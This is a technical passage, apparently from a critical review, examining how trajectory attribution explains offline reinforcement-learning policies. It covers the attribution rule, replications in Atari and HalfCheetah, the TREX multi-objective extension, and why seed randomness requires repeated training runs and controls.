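Deshmukh and colleagues say only that they assume a metric over the action space. They may have subtracted the software's action numbers. In the standard Atari numbering, "right" is 3, "left" is 4, and "left and fire" is 12. The distance from left to right would then be 1, and the distance from left to left-and-fire would be 8, although left and left-and-fire are much more alike. This would produce fewer ties than the simple distance and could explain why cluster 5 does not dominate. According to Feng and colleagues, the original code covers only the grid, so it does not show which distance Deshmukh and colleagues used for the games.

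This uncertainty makes it hard to interpret how often the rule chooses a cluster. A cluster can be chosen often mainly through tie-breaking, so its share of attributions does not measure how much the policy depends on it. In Breakout, Deshmukh and colleagues conclude from these shares that "depletion of a life" and corner shots from the right are the most important behaviours for learning. These two behaviours have the two smallest data distances. But removing the "depletion of a life" cluster changes the action in a smaller share of states than any of the other ten removals, and the cluster whose removal changes the action most often receives only two of the 42 attributions.

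### Continuous actions

An action in HalfCheetah is six real-valued torques, so two retrained policies will almost never be exactly equally far from the original action. The third step therefore usually leaves only one cluster, and the data distance isn't needed to break a tie. The rule then reduces to choosing the cluster whose removal changes the action most, whether that cluster contains a few pieces of trajectory or half the dataset.

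The overview figure in the 2023 paper describes a looser rule, which selects a retrained policy that suggests a different action and whose data are close to the original data. With continuous actions, practically every retrained policy suggests a different action, so the rule would always select the policy whose data are closest to the original. In HalfCheetah, it would choose cluster 9 in every state. But the published shares fit a total of 280 states, with cluster 9 chosen in 45 of them, so Deshmukh and colleagues cannot have applied this rule.

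The strict rule also gives a surprising result. These are the figures for the two clusters that the rule chose most often:

| HalfCheetah cluster | Mean squared action difference | Data distance | Attributions (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5489 | 0.0394 | 57 |
| 9 | 1.3453 | 0.0264 | 45 |

Cluster 7 ranks first, although its mean action difference is the second smallest of the ten clusters. Cluster 9 has the largest mean action difference and the smallest data distance, so on average it does better than cluster 7 by both criteria.

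This is possible because the rule works state by state, and an average can hide large changes in a few states. Suppose one removal changes the action by 3 in one state out of five and by 0.1 in the rest, while another changes it by 1 everywhere. The first has the smaller average, 0.68, but the larger change in a fifth of the states. Cluster 7 may contain experiences that matter a lot in some postures and hardly at all in others. If so, the attribution count is more informative than the average. Treating nearly equal distances as ties would not explain the result, because cluster 9 would then tend to win even more often. Publishing the distribution of action differences for each cluster would show whether cluster 7 has this pattern.

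The rule could still look for the least change of data if it used a threshold. It would keep every cluster whose removal changes the action by at least $\varepsilon$, and choose the one with the least data:

$$c_{\text{final}}=\arg\min_{k}\,\{\,|c_k| : \delta(\pi_{\text{orig}}(s),\pi_k(s))\ge\varepsilon\,\},$$

where $|c_k|$ is the number of steps in the cluster. Suppose that one removal takes out 9,000 steps and changes the action by 1.00, while another takes out 500 steps and changes it by 0.99. The strict rule chooses the first. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the threshold rule chooses the second, which is much closer to the stated aim. If no cluster reaches the threshold, it returns none. The difficulty is in choosing $\varepsilon$. It should at least exceed the typical difference between two policies trained on the same data.

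### Comparing probabilities and values

Comparing only the chosen actions ignores how much their probabilities change. Suppose the original policy gives "right" a probability of 0.55 and "down" 0.45, and retraining without a cluster reverses these numbers. The most likely action changes, although the policy has hardly changed. In another state, removing the cluster lowers the probability of "right" from 0.95 to 0.52, a much larger change that leaves "right" as the most likely action.

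*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which attributes the behaviour of agents that gather their own data, uses the logarithm of the action's probability, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, as the quantity to explain. Its scores come from gradients, but the same quantity works with retraining. The measure would be

$$\log\pi_{\text{orig}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_j(a\mid s).$$

In the two examples, it gives 0.20 and 0.60, so the second removal has three times the effect of the first. It can also be negative, which means the action became more likely without the cluster. However, exact ties would almost disappear, so the original rule would have the same problem as with continuous actions and would again need a threshold.

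These probabilities come from one trained network, whereas the removal effect is defined by shares of training runs. They also depend partly on the algorithm. In soft actor-critic, for example, a stronger reward for varied actions makes the probabilities more even. Comparing them makes sense here because the original and retrained policies use the same settings. Deshmukh and colleagues treat their policies as deterministic, so there are no probabilities to compare unless one goes back to the scores the policy uses to pick its action.

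Value estimates can show whether a changed action matters. The action-value difference in the grid table is the average over states of

$$\bigl|\,Q_{\text{orig}}(s,\pi_{\text{orig}}(s))-Q_{\text{orig}}(s,\pi_j(s))\,\bigr|,$$

where $Q_{\text{orig}}$ is the original policy's value estimate. Removing cluster 1 and removing cluster 5 each change two cells, but the average difference is 0.0016 for the first and 0.0393 for the second. If the average covers the same 49 cells, that is about 0.04 per changed cell for cluster 1 and 0.96 for cluster 5. Reaching a goal earns 1 and falling into lava costs 1, so the second figure represents a serious mistake, while the first could be a choice between two almost equally good routes. The attribution rule treats both kinds of change alike.

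However, a value comparison can miss the cluster that led to an action. If two routes are equally good, the value difference between them is zero, even if the policy took one because of the removed cluster. The comparison also relies on the original policy's value estimates for actions it would not take. In offline learning, some of those actions may be rare in the data, which makes their estimates unreliable.

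An explanation can also cover behaviour across many states. *RL-IF* (2026) measures what happens when training leaves out one use of a recorded experience, and as its target it takes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\bigr].$$

The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the extra reward expected from action $a$ compared with the policy's average in state $s$. The target falls when a policy gives more probability to actions that are better than average. The states, actions and advantages come from a fixed reference policy, so any difference in the target reflects a change in the probabilities. The target is useful for finding which data helped or harmed performance, but less useful for explaining a single decision, because improvements in some states can cancel losses in others.

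*BXRL* (2026) allows any measure of behaviour in place of the single action, provided the measure is differentiable, because the method uses gradients. Retraining also works with measures that aren't differentiable. For example, a developer could run the original and each retrained policy through the same set of games and compare how often the submarine surfaces with less than a quarter of its oxygen left. The explanation would then address a behaviour the developer cares about and would not depend on the choice of one game screen.

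Some policies don't provide usable probabilities. A *diffusion policy*, common in robotics, refines random noise into an action over many steps, which makes the probability of a given action hard to compute. *CUPID* (2025), a paper on selecting robot demonstrations, reports that the usual substitute, the training loss for that action, works poorly in gradient-based attribution. The training examples ranked most influential by this method rarely resembled the situations they were supposed to explain. With retraining, one can sample many actions from the original and retrained policies in the same state and compare the two sets, including their spread.

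## Experiments, replications and human studies

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on the grid, Seaquest and HalfCheetah. The grid recordings came from other trained agents, and the recordings for the two larger tasks came from public collections. Two groups repeated the experiments in 2024. One found that several results did not carry over to the larger tasks, and the other judged the method effective.

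### Trajectories named for single actions

Besides the move right in grid cell (1,1), the 2023 paper illustrates the method on actions from each of the larger tasks.

In Seaquest, the original policy steers the submarine left in one game situation, and the method selects three 30-step pieces as the explanation. Deshmukh and colleagues interpret them as the submarine lining up to face enemies coming from the left. Their figure shows six moments from each piece and the action recorded at each moment. None of the 18 actions is a plain "left". Ten have a leftward component, such as "left and fire", six go right, and two only fire. The interpretation may still be correct, but someone who saw the same pieces without the caption might as easily describe them as "fighting".

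For HalfCheetah, each action is a set of six torques, such as 0.95 at the back thigh and −0.84 at the back foot. The method explains these torques with recordings of the robot getting up from the floor. This shows an advantage of explaining actions through trajectories, since most people can understand such a recording more easily than a list of torques. But a few illustrations can't show how often the explanations are this clear.

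Deshmukh and colleagues take the two distant walks in the grid example as evidence that experience far from a state can strongly influence the action there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added a measure of distance and confirmed that distant trajectories mattered in the grid. But the retraining only tested the effect of removing the whole cluster that contained the distant walks. A more direct test would remove only the trajectories in that cluster that never pass through (1,1) and then retrain. If the policy still moved right, the distant walks alone would not explain the move.

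### Value estimates after each removal

If every cluster holds useful experience, a policy trained without one should do worse. Deshmukh and colleagues check this with the *initial state value*, the total reward that a learned value function predicts from the start of an episode. They write that the original policy's estimate matches or exceeds those of the retrained policies in all three tasks, and infer that the original policy benefits from access to every behaviour.

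Their own figures contradict this for two tasks. In Seaquest, removing cluster 5 or 7 raises the estimate from the original policy's 86.0 to 87.3 or 89.2. In HalfCheetah, removing cluster 3, 5 or 7 raises it from 131.5 to 133.5, 138.8 or 135.7. The table shows how many removals raised the estimate in the original experiments and in the replication by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who added the Atari game Q*Bert.

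| Task | 2023 experiments | 2024 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0 of 10 | none |
| Seaquest | 2 of 8 with soft actor-critic, 0 of 8 with BCQ | none |
| HalfCheetah | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Breakout | 2 of 11 | none |
| Q*Bert | not tested | 2 of 5 |

In the replication, the claim holds for Breakout by a margin of only 0.001. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to write the code for everything except the grid. They trained their policies only briefly, so their HalfCheetah result may be due to unfinished training.

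These counts are weak evidence when each policy comes from a single training run. If removing a cluster made no difference, the original HalfCheetah policy would be one of eleven equivalent runs, and every count from 0 to 10 would be equally likely, including 3 and 7. The clean result for the grid would occur by chance one time in eleven. The comparisons within a task also use the same original run, so one lucky run can make every cluster look useful.

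The differences in the grid are also very small. Each ordinary step carries a penalty of 0.1 and reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, so the original estimate of 0.306 is roughly the total reward for reaching a goal in eight moves, ignoring discounting. Removing cluster 3, which contains journeys to a goal through the middle of the grid, lowers the estimate by 0.020, a fifth of the penalty for one step. Removing cluster 4 lowers it by 0.007, and no other removal lowers it by more than 0.0015. The policy can evidently learn to reach a goal about equally well without most of the clusters.

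In Seaquest, some differences are large, but they don't match the explanations. Removing cluster 3 cuts the value estimate from 86.0 to 3.0, yet the attribution rule chooses this cluster in only 4 of 124 states. Clusters 5 and 7, whose removal raises the estimate, account for 71 states. A group of recordings can be essential for playing well overall without being the one the rule picks for a particular action, so these results are compatible, but the value estimates cannot confirm the attributions. The fall to 3.0 could also come from a training run that failed for other reasons, and only repeated runs could rule that out.

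A higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. Deshmukh and colleagues label Seaquest cluster 5 "submarine bursts", meaning collisions with enemies. A value function learns from such recordings that collisions reduce reward. Without them, it may predict a higher reward because it was trained on fewer collisions, even if the submarine collides just as often or more. The scale of the estimates is also unclear. For the same game and recordings, the original policy's estimate is 86.0 with soft actor-critic and 1.39 with BCQ. Reward scaling or soft actor-critic's bonus for varied actions might account for some of the gap, but at least one of these numbers cannot be an ordinary game score. Having each policy play the game and counting its points would avoid both problems.

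As a second argument from the same tables, Deshmukh and colleagues report that the retrained policies whose actions differ most from the original's also choose the actions that the original policy rates as worse, and that the two measures are highly correlated in Seaquest and HalfCheetah. Their figures give a correlation of 0.99 across the ten clusters for HalfCheetah, but only 0.45 for Seaquest, which falls to −0.58 without cluster 3. The HalfCheetah result is weaker support than it seems, because if the value function is smooth, larger changes in torque will usually produce larger differences in value, whatever caused the changes.

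### Whether other researchers find the same clusters

Other researchers can check an explanation that refers to "filling oxygen" only if they also find a cluster of recordings showing that behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recovered the published meanings of the clusters in the grid, but in Seaquest they could match only one of the three named behaviours.

The change in the clusters affects the explanations more directly than the value results, since every explanation names a cluster. Without the original code for Seaquest, the replication cannot show whether the clusters changed because of the encoder, the way the trajectories were cut or the clustering algorithm. Publishing the list of trajectory pieces in each cluster would let others repeat the retraining without first reproducing the clustering.

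Feng and colleagues were more favourable. They also rebuilt Seaquest and HalfCheetah, tried another way of clustering the trajectories, and concluded from both the reproduction and their additional experiments that the method is effective. This conflicts only partly with the findings of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who check the method's claims one at a time in each task, while Feng and colleagues judge the method as a whole. The method could give sensible explanations for many actions even if some removals raise the value estimate. For someone deciding whether to rely on a particular explanation, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' separate results are more useful because they show that the evidence is strongest in the grid and weaker in the larger tasks.

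### What people choose

The human study by Deshmukh and colleagues had two parts. In the first, ten participants saw a grid cell and the policy's action there, and picked the trajectory they thought best explained the action. The options were two trajectories attributed by the method, one chosen at random, and one from a different cluster. Participants picked an attributed trajectory 70 per cent of the time, averaged over three rounds.

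Random guessing would give 50 per cent, since two of the four options were attributed. If all ten people answered in all three rounds, 70 per cent is 21 of 30 answers, and independent guesses would produce at least that many about 2 per cent of the time. So people probably did prefer the attributed trajectories, but the 30 answers are not independent, which weakens the evidence. If one attributed walk in a round passes through the cell and turns the right way, most people will pick it for that reason, and the study then has closer to three independent observations than 30.

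In the second part, participants marked every trajectory they considered relevant. On average, nine of the ten participants marked one of the two attributed trajectories, but they often considered the other no more relevant than a random one. People may have overlooked a real cause, as Deshmukh and colleagues conclude, or the method may have selected the second trajectory only because of the other trajectories in its cluster.

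Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the study with 20 people, who chose an attributed trajectory about 72.5 per cent of the time. This makes it less likely that the original figure was a fluke of having only ten participants, but the study still measures only plausibility.

A much simpler method that retrains nothing could do just as well in such a study. It names any recorded walk that passes through the cell and makes the same move. People would probably choose these walks at least as often as the ones Deshmukh and colleagues attributed, because these walks look so relevant. But the simple method doesn't test what happens when those walks are missing from the training data. If the action really does depend on a distant walk, as Deshmukh and colleagues argue for cell (1,1), a faithful explanation would include that walk, and people would often reject it. The study would then give the simple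 method the better score and penalize the 2023 paper for its most interesting finding.

People may also struggle to use the explanations in the tasks that need them most. Feng and colleagues extended the human study beyond the grid and found that the explanations seemed harder to interpret in more complex environments. This is unsurprising, since a whole walk on the grid fits into one picture, whereas a Seaquest piece has 30 steps with several moving enemies, and the viewer has to work out which part matters. The difficulty is still a serious limitation, because people can often explain the policy's moves in a small grid without any help.

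A better study would measure whether an explanation helps people do a task. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes measures for debugging, where developers need to understand why a decision went wrong, and for teaming, where people or other agents work with the system and use explanations for coordination, trust or accountability.

Debugging would be the more natural test for trajectory attribution. Researchers could add faulty recordings to the training data, such as walks in which falling into lava earns a reward, and train a policy that learns the resulting mistake. They could then ask two groups of developers to find the faulty recordings, one with the attributions and one without. Since the researchers would know which recordings they had added, they could score the answers against the truth instead of the method's own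 output. They would also need to check that the faulty recordings reliably produce the mistake, which they could do by training policies without them.

### Explaining a trade-off between two goals

*TREX* applies the method to simulated robots that each have two goals. In MO-HalfCheetah, the two-legged robot earns one reward for speed and another for saving energy. In MO-Swimmer, a chain of linked segments swims through a fluid and earns rewards for distance and for saving energy. In MO-Ant, the four-legged robot earns rewards for distance in two directions. A *preference* sets how much weight the policy gives each goal. With a preference of (0.25, 0.75), the second goal counts three times as much as the first.

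The policy to be explained, called the expert, is a decision transformer that takes the preference as an input. For each preference, *TREX* records 25 episodes of the expert, each up to 500 steps long, and replaces the expert's action with a random one 5 per cent of the time. It cuts these recordings into 20-step pieces and groups them with k-means, choosing the number of clusters by how well separated they are. It then trains a smaller decision transformer to imitate the behaviour in all the pieces, and another for each cluster with that cluster left out. *TREX* runs these policies and compares the rewards they earn. This improves on comparing value estimates, because the rewards come from what the robot actually does.

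For each goal $i$, *TREX* computes the relative loss of return when cluster $c$ is missing,

$$\Delta R^i=\frac{R^i_k-R^i_c}{R^i_k},$$

where $R^i_k$ is the total reward of the policy trained on all the pieces and $R^i_c$ that of the policy trained without the cluster. A negative number therefore means that the reward went up. The influence of the cluster on the trade-off is

$$\mathrm{RAS}(c)=\left|\,w_1\Delta R^1-w_2\Delta R^2\,\right|,$$

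where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights in the preference. The published formula has $\Delta R^1$ in both places, which would make every score zero at equal weights, but the published scores show that the second term should be $\Delta R^2$.

The clearest results come from MO-HalfCheetah with equal weights:

| Imitating policy | Speed reward | Energy-saving reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all pieces | 1,781 | 2,129 |
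| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Removing cluster 0 raises the speed reward by 34 per cent and lowers the energy-saving reward by 15 per cent. *TREX* reports that this cluster shows small, slow hops, while clusters 1 and 2 show longer and faster strides. A policy trained without the slow hops has less slow movement to imitate, so it makes sense that it runs faster. Removing the fast strides of cluster 2 has the opposite effect.

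In its discussion, *TREX* states that removing cluster 0 improved energy saving and reduced speed, and that the cluster was therefore responsible for the robot's speed. The table and the description of the videos both show the reverse. The error probably comes from the sign of $\Delta R^i$, which is negative when a reward increases. A developer who relied on the discussion to save energy might remove the recordings of slow hops in cluster 0, which help to save it.

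Cluster 1 is harder to explain. *TREX* describes its strides as fast, yet removing it raises the speed reward by 24 per cent. This would make sense if cluster 1 were faster than cluster 0 but slower than the average of all the pieces. Measuring the average speed in each cluster would show whether that is so. If these averages alone predict how each removal changes the speed, the retraining adds little to what one could learn from the recordings.

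Removing either cluster 0 or cluster 1 also raises the average of the two rewards by more than 7 per cent. With equal weights, this average is what the policy should maximise. Perhaps the expert's slower movements hold the imitating policy back. But the tables give only one result for each policy, so the policy trained on all the pieces might just have turned out worse than usual.

The score itself can also mislead. In MO-Ant with equal weights, removing cluster 0 lowers the two distances by 14 and 13 per cent, but the score is only 0.004 because the two losses nearly cancel. This is intended, since the score measures a change in the balance between the goals. With unequal weights, however, it doesn't do that consistently. If removing a cluster lowers both rewards by 10 per cent, their ratio stays the same. At weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the score is nevertheless

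$$|0.25\times0.10-0.75\times0.10|=0.05.$$

In contrast, a removal that lowers the first reward by 9 per cent and the second by 3 per cent scores zero at these weights, even though it changes the balance between them. Using $|\Delta R^1-\Delta R^2|$ would avoid this.

The published scores for MO-HalfCheetah leave out the weights, while those for the other two robots include them. The highest MO-HalfCheetah score, 0.488 for cluster 0, would be 0.244 with the weights. That is below the highest MO-Ant score, 0.418, so the order of the two scores reverses when both include the weights.

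For a preference of (0.75, 0.25), removing any one cluster changes the rewards by less than 5 per cent in MO-HalfCheetah and MO-Swimmer. *TREX* notes this without explaining it. Several clusters may contain the same useful behaviour, or the clusters may not separate behaviours that matter, and the rewards alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

For some preferences, the imitating policy matches the expert poorly. In MO-Swimmer with equal weights, the expert scores 129.9 for distance, while the policy trained on all the pieces scores 100.2, or 23 per cent less. The policy trained without cluster 2 scores 125.9, so removing that cluster brings the result closer to the expert. With a preference of (0.25, 0.75), the imitating policy scores 36 per cent higher for distance than the expert. In MO-Ant with equal weights, the imitating policy falls 17 per cent short of the expert in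 the first direction, while no removal changes that distance by more than 14 per cent.

*TREX* acknowledges that imitation may introduce small shifts in behaviour and suggests improving the imitation. Even a perfect imitation would not show which experiences led the expert to behave as it does, because *TREX* never removes any of the expert's own training data. Finding this out would require dividing that data into groups and retraining the expert without each group in turn.

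## Separating the effect of removal from training randomness

A difference between one original policy and one retrained policy may come from removing the cluster or from randomness in training. To tell which, we need to know how often two policies trained on the same data choose different actions.

### Why the same data can produce different policies

A training run uses random numbers in several places. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), the seeds control the initial weights, the choice of examples for each batch, several sampling steps inside the algorithm, and chance events in the test games. The dataset is the same for every seed. Hardware can also cause variation, because parallel processors may sum numbers in a different order and round them differently.

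Fixing every source of randomness in training can make a run exactly repeatable. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which trained agents on small grid tasks, repeated six runs with their original seeds and got the same final weights, bit for bit.

Deshmukh and colleagues give each retrained policy the original's initial weights, but the batches still differ. Offline training typically picks a batch by drawing random record numbers. Suppose the generator draws 5,000 in both runs. If the software has deleted 300 earlier records before retraining, that number now points to a different record. The two policies therefore learn from different examples from the first batch onward, including examples unrelated to the removed cluster.

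Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of networks with the same initial weights and the same sequence of batches, but changed one copy slightly at a chosen point in training. Changing a single weight early in training reliably made the two copies diverge. The same change had much less effect later, and networks that started from pretrained weights were far more stable. These were image and language networks, not policies, but the result shows why sharing initial weights does little to keep two runs similar when those weights are random.

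Even starting from pretrained weights may not eliminate differences between seeds. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained four kinds of robot policy on the same demonstrations with different seeds. For the two pretrained kinds, the seed affected only the sampling order and noise. One of them, SmolVLA, still differed between seeds, mainly in whether the arm started moving. The other showed no detectable difference. The variation between seeds therefore has to be measured on the policy in question.

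When a policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, a tiny change in the network can also change its choice if two actions have almost equal values. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a few training updates changed the preferred action in a large fraction of states in a typical Atari set-up. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how an update on one batch also changes the network's outputs for states outside that batch. So two policies may disagree merely because one stopped training slightly later.

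### How often unchanged data leads to disagreement

Take a state with two possible actions, left and right. Suppose 60 per cent of the policies trained on all the data choose left, and 50 per cent of those trained without a cluster do. The removal effect on "left" is 0.10. If we train one policy of each kind, independently, they disagree with probability

$$0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.5=0.50.$$

Two policies that were both trained on all the data disagree with probability $2\times0.6\times0.4=0.48$. Nearly all of the disagreement between the original and retrained policies would therefore have occurred without removing any data.

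Subtracting 0.48 from 0.50 still doesn't quite isolate the effect of removal, because removing data can also make training more consistent. Suppose 90 per cent of the policies choose left once the cluster is gone. The removal effect is now −0.30, three times as large in magnitude as before, but a full-data policy and a retrained one disagree only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for two full-data policies.

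A better baseline averages the disagreement within both groups of runs. If $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the shares of runs that choose action $a$ with and without the cluster, then

$$1-\sum_a p_aq_a=\frac12\Bigl[\bigl(1-\sum_a p_a^2\bigr)+\bigl(1-\sum_a q_a^2\bigr)\Bigr]+\frac12\sum_a(p_a-q_a)^2.$$

The left side is the disagreement between the two groups, the bracket contains the disagreement within each group, and the last term is the part due to the removal. This last term is 0.01 in the first example and 0.09 in the second, and it is zero only if the shares are the same in both groups. Estimating it requires several training runs with the removed data and several without it, because measuring disagreement within a group requires at least two policies.

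### The Atari results

Deshmukh and colleagues measure *action contrast*, the share of states in which the retrained policy chooses a different action from the original. They do not report the action contrast between two policies trained on all the data. A rough substitute for this baseline is the disagreement expected between two unrelated policies that choose every action equally often, which is $1-1/k$ for $k$ actions.

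| Game | Actions | Unrelated uniform policies | 2023 experiments | 2024 replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 18 | 94.4% | 89.8–94.0% | 0–37.5% |
| Breakout | 4 | 75.0% | 66.9–76.0% | 0–100% |
| Q*Bert | 6 | 83.3% | not tested | 0–100% |

Seaquest has 18 actions because the joystick can stay centred or point in eight directions, with or without firing. Deshmukh and colleagues don't state how many they used, but their figures show combinations from the full set, such as "down, right and fire". Abdel Sadek and colleagues report four actions for Breakout and six for Q*Bert.

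The 2023 contrasts are close to what unrelated policies would produce if they chose evenly among actions. The average contrast in Seaquest is 92 per cent, which corresponds to an even choice among 12 or 13 actions. The average in Breakout is 73 per cent, which corresponds to between three and four. Real policies don't choose evenly, however, and two unrelated policies that favour the same few actions would agree more often. The published tables don't give the frequency of each action, so they can't show whether the retrained policies agree with the original more often than chance would predict.

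The figures are also hard to explain by the removals alone. If Deshmukh and colleagues tested all eight Seaquest policies on the same states, at least 36 per cent of those states had a different action after all eight removals. If the missing data caused every one of these changes, the original action in each of those states would have to depend on each of the eight clusters separately. That is possible, but frequent switching between actions of nearly equal value is a simpler explanation. By the original policy's estimates, the replacement actions in Seaquest were worse by an average of only about 2 per cent of the value at the start of an episode.

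HalfCheetah may have the same problem. Its torques lie between −1 and 1, and two independent uniform draws from that range have a mean squared difference of 0.67. The published differences range from 0.48 to 1.35. If these are averages per torque, some are smaller than the difference between two random torques and others are larger. Chance alone could still produce differences above 0.67 between policies that often use torques near the limits.

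Deshmukh and colleagues' Seaquest tables for soft actor-critic and BCQ give the same eight contrasts to four decimal places, from 0.8976 to 0.9395. The contrasts should differ between algorithms because, unlike the data distances, they depend on the policies, and the value estimates and attribution shares in the two tables do differ. Coincidence is not a realistic explanation, so one column may be a copy of the other, though the tables don't show which algorithm the values belong to. The contrasts therefore can't support the claim that the method gives consistent results across algorithms, and the only other evidence for it is the similar attribution shares.

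The replication found much lower contrasts in Seaquest. On average over five seeds, three of the eight removals changed no actions, four changed 12.5 per cent of them, and one changed 37.5 per cent. For three of the five removals with any effect, the standard deviation across seeds was larger than the average. So even in Seaquest, a single run could have ranked the clusters very differently.

These lower numbers don't show that fully trained policies are stable, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained for only 1,000 updates, which may have left policies with similar initial weights close to where they started. Their five contrasts were 0, 0, 0, 51 and 100 per cent in Breakout, and 0, 0, 93, 99 and 100 per cent in Q*Bert. Such all-or-nothing values would arise if each policy chose the same action almost everywhere. Neither set of results can settle how stable fully trained policies are,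 but a comparison of two full-data policies trained for as long as the original ones would.

### Measured variation between seeds

Performance can vary noticeably between seeds even when the data stays the same. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) trained offline policies to reach goals in four simulated environments and reports success-rate variances of about 0.001 to 0.006, or standard deviations of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. The paper describes this variation as small for comparing algorithms, but does not report how often two policies choose the same action.

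Two training runs can be similarly successful but behave differently. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the average difference between two runs' action distributions over the states that policies from the algorithm visit. This suits trajectory attribution better than comparing scores, and it gives no weight to states that no policy would reach. Their experiments use agents that gather their own data, which adds variation that a fixed dataset would not have.

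*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) releases every policy from its training runs on 114 fixed datasets, including some from Atari games. Researchers could use these policies to measure disagreement between policies without training new ones, provided they compare runs that differ only in the seed.

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained supervised models on many random subsets of the data, with several seeds for each subset, and divided the variance due to the seed by the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for a language model answering questions about text, and 0.39 for one predicting text. At these ratios, with one run per subset, the seed accounts for 77, 16 and 28 per cent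 of the variance between models, respectively.

Testing a policy on more states doesn't separate the effect of removal from training randomness. The Seaquest contrasts differ by such small steps that they must come from more than 1,600 states, so they are precise measurements of particular pairs of policies, but each pair still represents only one retraining. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of reasoning in policies that can decline to act, found that the measured effect for one training objective changed sign across three seeds (+0.046, −0.070 and +0.110), even though each result was statistically significant within its own run.

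When researchers measure behaviour by having policies play test games, the games also add noise. In *Memory or a Clock?*, this noise accounted for 16 per cent of the variance between seeds for agents with memory and 37 per cent for agents without it. Repeating the test games reduces this noise, but researchers can learn about the remaining variance only from more training runs.

### Why choosing the largest change favours noisy retrainings

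The attribution rule looks for the removal that changes the action most. With continuous actions, this favours clusters whose removal makes training less consistent. Suppose a torque has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over full-data runs, and mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ over runs without cluster $j$. For one independent run of each kind, the expected squared difference is

$$(\mu-\mu_j)^2+\sigma^2+\sigma_j^2.$$

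Suppose the torque has a standard deviation of 0.1 across full-data runs. Removing cluster A lowers the average torque by 0.5 and leaves the standard deviation at 0.1, so the expected squared difference between a full-data run and a run without A is 0.27. Removing cluster B leaves the average torque unchanged but raises the standard deviation to 0.6, which gives 0.37. B scores higher, although only A consistently pushes the torque in one direction.

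Picking the removal with the largest measured change makes training randomness a bigger problem. Suppose ten removals each change an action by 1.0 on average. For nine of them, the change varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and for the tenth the standard deviation is 0.5. The tenth will show the largest change about 38 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if all ten varied equally. The largest measured change is also likely to be an overestimate, because a removal is more likely to be picked when chance has inflated its change.

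Two of the published results fit this pattern. In Seaquest, a failed training run could explain both the value estimate of 3.0 and why that policy has the highest contrast. In HalfCheetah, the policy whose actions differ most from the original policy's also has the lowest value estimate, 83.6 compared with the original's 131.5.

With several runs per condition, the distributional measures of Mlodozeniec and colleagues can distinguish a removal that shifts an action from one that only makes it less predictable. In the torque example, cluster A has a large influence on the mean and cluster B on the variance. Both are real effects of the data, but they support different explanations, namely that A's recordings made the torque higher and that B's made it more predictable.

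Earlier studies reported that gradient-based methods couldn't predict the result of retraining without a single example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this may reflect noise in the retraining, because removing one example barely changes the distribution of retraining results, so it takes many runs to see the difference. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) had similarly found that retraining results vary with the initial weights and the composition of batches. Because of this variation, a single retraining measures the effect of a removal directly but imprecisely.

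### Controls

The most basic control is to repeat the full-data training with new seeds. Suppose a policy trained without one cluster disagrees with a full-data policy in 92 per cent of Seaquest states. This is unremarkable if two full-data policies disagree in 90 per cent of states, but it is strong evidence that the removal had an effect if they disagree in only 20 per cent. Repeating the training for each removal as well makes it possible to subtract the noise, as in the formula for disagreement above.

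For continuous outcomes, the method of Vary and colleagues works with as few as two seeds per subset. Suppose each of ten removals has two runs, and the ten average torques have a variance of 0.05. If the variance between runs of the same removal is 0.08, noise contributes $0.08/2=0.04$ to the variance of the averages, leaving only 0.01 for real differences between clusters. This corrected figure would be rough, since their experiments used many more than ten subsets, but it would still be a reason not to rank the clusters.

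Removing random groups of the same size controls for the amount of data, and it can also test the whole attribution rule. Researchers can shuffle the pieces of data among the clusters, keeping each cluster's size, then retrain a policy without each cluster in turn and record the largest change. If they do this 19 times and the largest change from the real clusters exceeds those from all the shuffles, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 20. This test accounts for the luck involved in selecting the largest change, because researchers select the largest change from each shuffle too.

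Paired seeds give the full-data run and the removal run the same random numbers. Pairing helps only if the two outcomes remain correlated. With equal variances and a correlation of $r$, it multiplies the number of runs needed by $1-r$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number. Kwok and colleagues' findings suggest that the correlation will often be weak when training starts from random weights and stronger when it starts from a pretrained network. Ilyas and Engstrom's fixed schedule, in which deleted examples keep their place but have zero weight, should preserve more of the correlation.

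Even with perfect pairing, a changed action may only show that training is sensitive to any disturbance. A fair comparison therefore needs another pair of runs in which a random group of data is removed. If removing the random group changes the action for as many seeds as removing the cluster does, the cluster's content doesn't explain the action.

Testing ten clusters also gives ten chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by testing each cluster at the 0.5 per cent significance level instead of the usual 5 per cent, and it remains valid when the tests share the same full-data runs. Alternatively, one can choose the cluster using one set of seeds and then test only that cluster with new seeds for both conditions. This requires only one test per action and gives a fair estimate of the effect.

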